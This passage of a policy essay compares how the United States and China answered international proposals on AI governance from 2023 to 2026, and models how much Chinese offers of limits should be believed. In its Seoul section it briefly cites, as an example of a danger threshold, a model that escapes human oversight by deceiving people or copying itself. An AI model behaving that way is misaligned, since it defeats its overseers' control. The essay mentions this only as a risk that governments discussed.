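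On 12 February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members, and this time the American delegate insisted on a vote. The Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, according to Newsday.

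The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American objections. The American delegate opposed the panel "as currently constituted", which sounds like a complaint about its make-up. She also called the panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. That is an objection to their existence, which Washington could have put to a vote in August. She warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

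That last worry doesn't match the panel's powers. Its job is to write an annual report that summarises existing research. Tanner and colleagues write that when the panel delivered its first report in July, the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A defender of the American vote could reply that governments that want global rules will later cite an official UN assessment when they write them. That is a reasonable fear if you oppose global rules, but it means Washington was refusing what the panel might lead to.

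China voted for the panel, and its delegate then urged the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". A country could support a panel on those terms whether or not it wanted safety rules.

As in Paris, the American refusal didn't stop anything. Washington has no veto in the General Assembly, and the panel started work without its approval. But a scientific panel is less useful when the country with most of the frontier developers rejects it. According to the panel's own report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 15 percent for China.

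### New Delhi, where both signed

Nine days after voting against the panel, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI summit, the next in the series that began at Bletchley. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. Britain, the other country that had refused in Paris, also signed, according to ThePrint (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

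The declaration's terms were easy to accept. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. The declaration's seven pillars include access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems, and it stresses respect for national sovereignty.

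Washington signed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, so it does not refuse every joint text on AI. Like the Paris declaration, which it refused, the New Delhi text is non-binding, calls for secure and trustworthy AI, says that poorer countries should share in the benefits, and was signed by China. So neither China's presence nor a sentence about safety was enough to keep the Americans away. The most obvious reason Washington might have preferred the New Delhi text is its emphasis on sovereignty, compared with the Paris wording on international governance.

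The United States may also have had a commercial reason to endorse the host's declaration. Its delegation had come to New Delhi to sell American AI, and refusing the declaration would have been awkward. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) announced American loans and other support for countries that buy AI systems from the United States, along with a programme to send Peace Corps volunteers to help install them. In the same speech he said: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up an atmosphere of fear, and told his audience that putting their own people first didn't mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". His government then joined an effort of that kind by endorsing the declaration.

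The American signature in New Delhi therefore counts against the claim that Washington refuses everything, but it should get no more weight than China's signature in Paris, because neither required its government to give anything up. New Delhi shows only that by February 2026 both governments would accept level 1 of the ladder, provided the text imposed no obligations on them.

### Washington's own texts, and the word "pause"

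In the summer of 2026 American officials became more precise about what they opposed. At the start of June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that it hadn't yet decided how to do so. His remarks, reported by Nextgov, came before the hacking disclosures of July. Helberg was talking about partners and didn't say whether China could be one.

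Later that month he unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and rare earths. He wanted governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), and addressed the offer to free-market economies. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement there, Tanner and colleagues report. A week earlier, at the G7 summit in France, the leaders of the rich democracies had called for coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material and for compatible rules on protecting minors. Washington will evidently sign international texts on AI, including some substantive ones. It prefers to do so in groups that it leads or that exclude its rivals, and it rejects a UN body that claims authority to oversee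 the technology.

American attendance at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July fits this pattern. In February the American delegate had said that the forum went beyond what the UN was for. Washington still sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office rather than a minister, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* records more than 60 ministers at the meeting and delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue was not negotiating a treaty, and it produced a summary by its two chairs. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution later that month disagreed about whether the meeting had achieved much but agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any such forum.

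The latest and most important American refusal came on 23 September 2026, at a Security Council briefing on frontier AI that France convened as Council president. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He said America had already acted to keep the frontier moving safely, so there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and he told other governments to legislate for their own people. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports these remarks.

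Here an American official was finally answering a question about limits, the subject that matters most to advocates. A credible Chinese offer would undercut Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause, but Kratsios's reason doesn't depend on China. If American safeguards are good enough and other governments have no business setting limits, what Beijing would accept doesn't matter. The two men may have been addressing different audiences, since a speech at the UN invites remarks about sovereignty. But a Chinese offer is more likely to move Washington if Bessent's reason is the real one.

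The Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University, says the United States and China answered France "from opposite positions". In the same week, the two countries reached a bilateral deal on AI incidents. Washington's objections to global governance evidently didn't prevent it from dealing with China directly, so its UN votes don't reliably indicate what it would say to Beijing in private.

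### The refusals and signatures side by side

The table covers the multilateral occasions on which both governments had a chance to answer. Levels refer to the five-level ladder. The scientific panel falls between levels 1 and 2 because it gathers shared evidence but doesn't oblige any government to disclose anything. Only the last row reaches level 4, but the Council was holding a briefing, so Kratsios was rejecting an idea rather than a text.

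| Occasion | What it asked of governments | US answer | Chinese answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Affirm six priorities and support the planned UN panel and Dialogue | Refused | Signed | 1 |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | Create the panel and the Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | Joined the consensus | 1 to 2 |
| Security Council debate, September 2025 | Give views on governing AI | Rejected global governance; Trump separately offered AI to help verify the bioweapons ban | Backed a central role for the UN | 1 |
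| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Approve 40 experts | Voted against | Voted in favour | 1 to 2 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorse voluntary principles | Signed | Signed | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Attend and discuss | Sent a White House adviser | Took part | 1 |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Respond to the risks of frontier AI | Rejected global control and any pause | Took the opposite position on global governance | 4, as an idea |

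## What has Beijing signed, offered and declined?

China signed the Paris statement, voted for the UN's scientific panel and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so on most multilateral occasions since early 2025 it has been the government that agreed. Advocates who blame Washington take this as a sign that Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI too. Whether they are right depends on what China agreed to, especially whether each text set any limit on developing frontier models and whether it let anyone inspect compliance.

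### Catastrophic risk and equal rights, 2023

China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and signed the declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them, and that developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility to test them. The declaration is probably the most explicit multilateral statement about extreme risks that China has endorsed. But the governments promised only to study the risks together and to make policy at home as each saw fit, and did not agree to inspections or limits on development.

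Britain reserved the second day of the summit for a smaller group. That day, the United States, the European Union, several of their allies and leading companies agreed that governments would help test new models before and after release. China took no part, but that shouldn't count as a refusal, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions.

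Xi had announced China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, two weeks earlier. Safety advocates would welcome some of it. It called for a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and for people always to keep control of the technology. It also asked developers to build AI that others can review, monitor and trace. But the Initiative doesn't name a reviewer, and it doesn't limit how fast developers can train models.

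The rest of the Initiative concerns access. Beijing holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi spoke. Chinese officials must have drafted the text earlier, but they were clearly objecting to controls of this kind.

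### Capacity building, 2024

China's main success on AI at the UN is a resolution on capacity building for poorer countries, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. The United States supported it, three months after China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution covers only civilian AI. Its sponsors wanted richer countries to share technology, training and infrastructure, and to provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. It doesn't limit frontier development or provide for inspections, and it would spread AI more widely if governments carried it out.

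In September, China followed with a plan of action, which it presented at a meeting it held with Zambia during the General Assembly, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2024).

In Chinese diplomacy, "AI governance" therefore covers more than safety rules. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said in July 2026 that China was helping countries of the Global South build AI capacity so that they "benefit equally" from the technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Judging by the texts, Beijing's calls for stronger global governance are closer to offers of training places and cheap models than to proposals for a regulator. A minister from Laos or Zambia is more likely than an American to understand them this way.

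### The 2025 action plan and the new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, China's annual AI gathering in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about innovation, infrastructure, data, open-source software and the use of AI in industry and public services. The point on safety goes further than anything in the 2023 Initiative. The Chinese government wanted countries to assess risks promptly, build a testing and evaluation system, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Sharing threat information is level 2 on the ladder, and the incident channel of September 2026 is a bilateral version of it. A common testing system could become level 3, but the plan sets no threshold at which a model would count as dangerous, and it proposes no cap on development and no inspectors.

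Li also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. A year later, on 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports 29 signatories that day, including Russia and China. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total reached 38 by November. None of the July founders belongs to the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out.

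China was the first to ratify the agreement. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a summary of the ministry's briefing, says that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it and that Beijing would now work to get the organisation physically running. Russia's government accepted the agreement a week or so later. WAICO also held its first summit in Beijing that month. Reports leave it unclear when the treaty takes effect for everyone. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk (Клерк.ру), gives 26 November as the date for both the agreement and the Russian decree that accepted it. At the end of 2026, the organisation has members, a host city and a depositary, but hardly any record of activity.

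*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement's broad aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI's "healthy, orderly development" on a beneficial, safe and fair course. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, says the agreement's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Standards of this kind help a hospital in one country run software from another, and are different from the safety standards of level 3. Neither the Chinese summary nor the Russian accounts mention a limit on frontier development or a right to inspect anything.

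WAICO also has little authority over the models that worry advocates. China is the only one of its 38 members with developers near the frontier, so a cap adopted there would in practice bind China alone, and Beijing had an obvious reason not to propose one. Governments that joined to get more AI are also not natural allies for Beijing if it ever wants to limit AI. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian diplomat called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries and complained about technological restrictions, and Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

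When asked in July how WAICO relates to the UN, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was committed to advancing AI governance under the UN framework (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). He added that members would align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. That is coordination, but its purpose is to speed things up. Others see WAICO as a rival bloc. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, calls it China's answer to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

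### What China left unsigned

The most informative Chinese refusal came in Seoul in May 2024, at the summit after Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. Their examples included a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the agreement, while the United States, then under President Biden, did.

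In May 2024, the Seoul ministers only promised to work towards a shared threshold for danger, which belongs at level 3. They accepted no cap and no inspectors. Still, Washington took this step and Beijing didn't, so in the terms of the earlier model, Beijing was the binding constraint on that text. The positions reversed within a year, mainly because Washington's changed.

At the same summit, 16 companies signed separate voluntary commitments. They promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep below them. One of the 16 was Zhipu, a Beijing company now also known as Z.ai. Its signature is probably the closest any Chinese party has come to accepting a limit on frontier development, although it commits only the company. Chinese companies of that importance rarely make international promises that their government dislikes,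 so Beijing presumably had no strong objection. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, saying it had helped the Chinese military. An official in Beijing might conclude that the company had gained nothing by promising restraint.

China has also stopped endorsing the statements issued at the summits on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a modest call for responsible military use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, again including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it. By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had stopped too. Press reports counted 35 supporters among the 85 governments present, and neither China nor the United States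 was among them.

The 2024 text included a principle that humans should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi agreed with Biden on nearly the same point, so Beijing probably did not object to that principle. It may have objected to the rest of the document, or to the forum. China does discuss military AI at the UN, where its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, set out proposals in June 2026. He called the spread of AI in armed forces an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Washington similarly rejects UN bodies and then makes a deal with Beijing directly. Each government dislikes certain forums, so a missing signature may have more to do with the forum than with the text.

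The military summits bear only indirectly on frontier AI, since promises about weapons don't slow training runs. But they show that the obstacle to agreement has changed. Of the United States and China, only China declined to sign in 2024. By 2026 neither would sign, so if one had changed its mind, the other would still have been outside the agreement.

| Text | China's answer | Limit on frontier development? | Inspection? |
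|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Proposed it | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | None | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | None, but a promise to work on danger thresholds | None |
| UN resolution on capacity building, July 2024 | Proposed it | None | None |
| Blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Did not endorse | None; principles on military use | None |
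| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Proposed it | None | None |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Reportedly did not endorse | None; principles on military use | None |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Proposed, signed and ratified it | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries |

### The reply to the pacing proposal, September 2026

Beijing first had a chance to comment publicly on a prominent plan to limit AI in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI development to be paced, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed that call. Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. On Monday, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay.

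Many outlets reported Guo's answer as a refusal. NDTV Profit opened its story by saying that China had "pushed back against calls to slow the development of artificial intelligence". Forbes BiH, the Bosnian edition, ran the headline *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* ("China rejects calls to slow the development of AI"), but its reporter notes later in the article that Guo did not directly comment on the proposals to slow the pace.

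The article is accurate except for its headline. In the English version in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that AI matters for the well-being of all humanity, that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development", and that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will harm global AI governance and serve nobody. He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

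However, the reporter had asked about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, according to *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* in the state-run Global Times. "Fearmongering" could refer to either. In the newspaper's own translation, Guo warns against "spreading threat narratives" and "provoking confrontation", which fits Amodei's claim about China much better than the worry that AI might escape human control.

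A vague answer was also the safe one for a spokesman to give, whatever Beijing thought, because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later with AI on the agenda. If Guo had rejected pacing, he would have given away a bargaining position, and if he had welcomed it, he would have committed Xi to something before the talks.

Other Chinese commentators were less careful. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The editorial accused Amodei of planning to choke off China's progress to widen the technological gap, and only then to open conditional talks with Beijing about slowing down. The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them,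 the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepts that pacing needs Chinese cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had appealed for cooperation on safety, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Stan also quotes the commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof" that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI", which is a stronger statement than Guo's and comes from the government itself. But the ministry was already in a separate dispute with Washington. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying US models on an industrial scale through distillation, and the ministry responded on 9 September in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The Associated Press attributes a similar complaint,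 that America wants a "monopoly of the AI industry", to the ministry's reply on distillation. Whether it was responding to the essay or to the accusation, the ministry was attacking American motives and didn't discuss how fast anyone should develop AI.

Chinese security officials sounded more worried about the technology. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". On the day of Amodei's essay, a top security official, possibly the same man in the same article, accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Officials in the same ministries seem to hold both concerns sincerely.

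### Does Beijing reject limits, or limits that come with chip controls?

Beijing may not want limits and may have used Amodei's views on China as an excuse in September, or it may be open to discussing limits, but not while the people proposing them also want to cut off its chip supply. Guo's answer doesn't show which is true, because he was responding to both halves of the proposal at once and would probably have said much the same in either case.

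The other comments that month favour the second. Chinese critics objected mainly to America widening its lead first and then negotiating from it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American think tank, thought Beijing had an obvious question: if the United States wants help on frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Beijing would object to a pacing agreement that kept China behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that America's best models score 100 on some measure of ability and China's score 90. If both countries agree to gain only 5 points a year, China stays 10 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If chip controls also hold China to 3 points a year, the gap grows to 16 after three years. Under a common ceiling of 110, America would get there first and stop, and China could catch up in just under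 seven years, even at 3 points a year. All three are versions of pacing, and a Chinese negotiator could consistently reject the first two and accept the third. Beijing might want the third because it would let China catch up, and American hawks would dislike it for the same reason.

The earlier record gives less support to the second reading. Chinese officials wrote the Initiative, the action plan and the WAICO agreement themselves, so those texts had no American containment in them to object to. Beijing still never included a limit or proposed a ceiling that would suit it. The Seoul ministerial statement had no chip controls in it either. A fair reply is that the American controls of October 2022 were in force throughout, so Beijing has seen containment in everything from Washington since then. A government that expects to be refused, or to be bound alone, also has little reason to put a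 limit in writing. But China signed at Bletchley while the same controls were in force and, six months later, didn't sign at Seoul, where the text was more specific.

So the second reading better explains what was said in September, while the first better explains three years of Chinese drafting. Both could be partly true if Beijing objects to the American package and has also never worked out which limits it would accept. The clearest test would be to offer mutual limits without new chip restrictions, or even with some existing ones relaxed. Neither Amodei nor the American government has publicly made such an offer.

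### Development goals that would make Beijing refuse anyway

Even in a package without containment, limits on AI would conflict with goals that the Chinese government has for its own reasons, some much more than others.

Beijing's plans for using AI at home conflict least with a slowdown at the frontier. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Factories and hospitals can adopt today's models for years without needing better ones, so Beijing could slow the frontier and still meet most of these targets. Companies that sell the newest models would suffer, though, and AI is an important industry in China. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the country's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion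 yuan, about 175 billion dollars, in 2025.

Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI is harder to reconcile with a limit on AI. In a 2017 plan the State Council said that China should become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the current five-year plan, which runs to the same year, also makes AI a priority. A limit that kept today's ranking would prevent China from taking the lead, and Beijing would refuse it whether or not Washington eased its chip controls. A common ceiling would be easier for Beijing to accept, because China could at least draw level.

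Open models may be the most difficult case. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which is a large part of what China offers poorer countries. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 and said it would be the world's largest open-source model. On the same day Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI development should not be "a solo performance by any single country". He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and help for 30 of them with a Chinese weather-warning system. Limits on dangerous models would have to cover release, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If Beijing accepted a rule against publishing the strongest models, it would give up the most attractive part of its diplomacy, and members of WAICO might see less reason to belong.

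Xi also appealed to equal rights, telling the same audience to oppose the practice of "placing one's own security above that of other countries". For years Chinese diplomats have promised other governments that no one will shut them out of AI. If China and the United States agreed to cap frontier AI, the cap would last only if they kept everyone else below it, so Beijing would be enforcing the kind of restriction it has condemned for three years. Beijing might avoid this by seeking UN approval for a bilateral deal, but that would involve the Global Dialogue and other bodies whose authority Washington rejects.

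China is trying to replace American chips, and Huawei displayed a powerful new AI system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the July conference. Inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would learn how far this effort had got and which suppliers China still depends on. As long as Washington uses such knowledge to write export controls, Beijing has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, even if it were willing to accept the limit they came to check.

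## Why do hawks say that Chinese openness has never been tested?

For three years Beijing has supported cooperation on AI at summits and at the UN, but this has never obliged it to slow a training run or admit an inspector. No American president has publicly offered it mutual limits on frontier AI, so it has never had to accept or refuse them. Hawks conclude that Chinese support is almost no evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington proposed a binding agreement. Most also predict that Beijing would refuse, or would sign and cheat.

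### Who makes this reply

Chris McGuire makes the fullest version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit. He led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He accepts that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but thinks it wants one to get the technology it needs to catch up. He cites leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who argue that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire thinks scared Washington and Moscow into their first agreements nine months later. He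 concludes that Beijing is extremely unlikely to accept a limit that would stop it closing the gap, that nobody could verify such a limit, and that Beijing probably wouldn't keep it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a harsher view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank. They say that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and "intends to cheat". American companies would obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while Communist Party officials would ensure that nobody in China obeyed it. On this view, a treaty would be harmful even if China agreed to it.

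McBride and Thierer (2025) wrote in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published in Lawfare, that such treaties "will never bind illiberal nations". They favored dialogue but thought formal limits foolish. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay *Situational Awareness* that a treaty would be unstable. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be enormously tempted to break out, especially in a close race. He believes that only American leadership could produce a workable regime against the spread of superintelligence.

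Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute has been less certain. In November 2023, when Chinese scientists signed a paper on the dangers of AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, he told Henshall and Gordon (2023) of TIME that official approval of the paper might signal real concern, or that taking part in the safety discussion might simply buy China time. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), his report for the Center for a New American Security, blames China's "diplomatic intransigence" and recommends that Washington extend its lead as far as it can. Yet it rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium-low, the best score among the four areas it covers. Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) still considers a good-faith agreement politically infeasible, but points out that nobody in 1945 could have predicted the nuclear controls that followed.

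Distrust of Beijing doesn't follow party lines. After the May summit, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that he expected talks to involve theft of intellectual property. The Republican senator James Lankford supported the talks.

### When words carry information

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. In their model, one party knows something that the other needs to know, and can say anything without penalty. They showed that such talk can still inform the listener, but that it conveys less as the two parties' interests diverge, and nothing once they diverge far enough.

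Their best-known example can be put in AI terms. Suppose Beijing privately knows how far it would slow its own laboratories, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a complete stop), with every point equally likely. Washington would like to slow its laboratories by the same amount, and Beijing would like America to slow by 0.1 more than that. If Washington believed any figure it heard, Beijing would exaggerate, so Washington can't take the figure literally. The most that Beijing can credibly convey is whether its true number is above or below 0.3. If Beijing wants America to slow by an extra 0.25 or more, it can't credibly convey anything. When hawks say that the country that is behind wants everyone else to slow down, they are in effect claiming that this extra amount is large.

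Some Chinese statements are more credible than others. Beijing has little to gain by pretending to want warnings about rogue AI systems that threaten its hospitals, so its stated interest in a channel for reporting incidents is fairly credible even before it acts. Its stated interest in pacing AI development is harder to judge, because China would benefit from an American slowdown whether or not it slowed down too.

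Costly signals avoid this problem. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its word believable. It can sink costs, by giving up something it can't get back, or tie its hands, by making it harmful to back down later. Delaying the release of a profitable model would sink costs. Letting inspectors into data centres would tie a government's hands, because to cheat it would then have to expel them or risk exposure.

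Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied this to reassurance between rivals. A good reassuring gesture is a concession large enough that a government planning to exploit the other side wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy government would risk it. His main case is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections in a 1987 missile treaty, pulled out of Afghanistan and announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and Western leaders who had assumed the worst about Moscow changed their minds. This is a problem for advocates because McGuire's Chinese strategists read much the same history as a warning, and a general who thinks concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union won't recommend similar ones to Xi.

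### Offers that cost nothing

A government can offer almost anything if it expects to be refused. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing would lose 20 units of whatever it values by keeping a limit, and would gain 5 units of credit with other countries by proposing one. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Washington will refuse, its expected loss is 2 units, so proposing the limit brings a net gain of 3. If the chance of refusal is 50 percent, the expected loss is 10 and the net loss is 5. An insincere government would therefore propose limits while it was confident of a refusal and stop when agreement became likely.

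This supports the hawks, but it also means that Washington's own refusals make Chinese statements weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept. Each time an American official publicly rules out limits, Beijing can speak more warmly about them at less risk. Washington would learn more from those statements if there were a chance it would agree to limits.

Asia Society notes that Beijing listed the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. Beijing got the credit, though its announcement committed it only to a meeting.

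But China refused to endorse even a non-binding blueprint on military AI in 2024, which McBride and Thierer hold against it, and it stayed out of the Seoul ministers' promise to work on danger thresholds. These refusals suggest that China weighs even non-binding commitments before signing them, which makes its signatures slightly more informative. Nor has it made the sweeping but empty offer that the theory predicts, since no Chinese proposal so far contains a limit on frontier development. The lack of such an offer weakens the claim that China specializes in empty gestures, but it doesn't help those who call Washington the main obstacle either.

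### How much should a statement or an inspection change our minds?

In this example, Beijing is sincere if it would keep a limit on frontier AI as long as Washington kept the same one. The example starts with a 50 percent chance that Beijing is sincere. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a sincere government would voice support for cooperation 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent of the time, because support is popular and free. Beijing voices support. The probability that it is sincere becomes

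0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54 percent.

Three years of diplomacy would then have moved the estimate by four points. Suppose Washington offers mutual limits with inspection, which a sincere government would accept 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent. By the same calculation, the estimate rises to about 86 percent if Beijing accepts and falls to about 31 percent if it refuses. A refusal doesn't reduce it to zero because a sincere government might also refuse, for example out of fear that the inspectors would pass on what they saw to the officials who write export controls.

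Lists of encouraging statements need care for this reason. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists many encouraging signs, including Beijing's support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI and the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute in June 2025. Such statements aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a foreign ministry that has settled on a line will repeat it, and the tenth repetition adds almost nothing to the first. If ten statements were independent, each as weak as the one above, together they would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 85 percent. The Chinese safety institute is slightly better evidence because it takes staff and money, but an insincere government would also want an organization to represent it at meetings.

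The answers depend heavily on the starting estimate and on how often an insincere government would accept, and hawks would dispute both inputs. Dodge and Hochberg expect a government that intends to cheat to sign gladly. The table varies these two inputs and keeps the sincere government's acceptance rate at 60 percent.

| Starting estimate that Beijing is sincere | Chance that an insincere Beijing accepts | Estimate if it accepts | Estimate if it refuses |
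|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 12% | 8% |

In the second and fourth rows, Washington learns very little even from an acceptance. An insincere government accepts as often as it does in those rows only if it thinks it can get away with cheating, so the argument depends on whether inspection would catch the cheating.

### What a serious test would need

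The theory suggests five conditions for an offer whose answer would be worth having.

- It is specific. "Would you consider slowing down?" invites the kind of answer that Guo Jiakun gave in September. An offer that names a ceiling, a date and the models it covers forces a yes, a no or a counter-offer.
- It is reciprocal. If only China gives something up, both sincere and insincere governments will refuse, and the refusal will say nothing about either.
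- It is verifiable. Otherwise a cheater can accept at little cost, and an acceptance tells Washington as little as in the table's second and fourth rows.
- It is costly to accept. A promise to share best practices doesn't separate a government that wants limits from one that likes meetings.
- It comes from someone able to deliver the American side.

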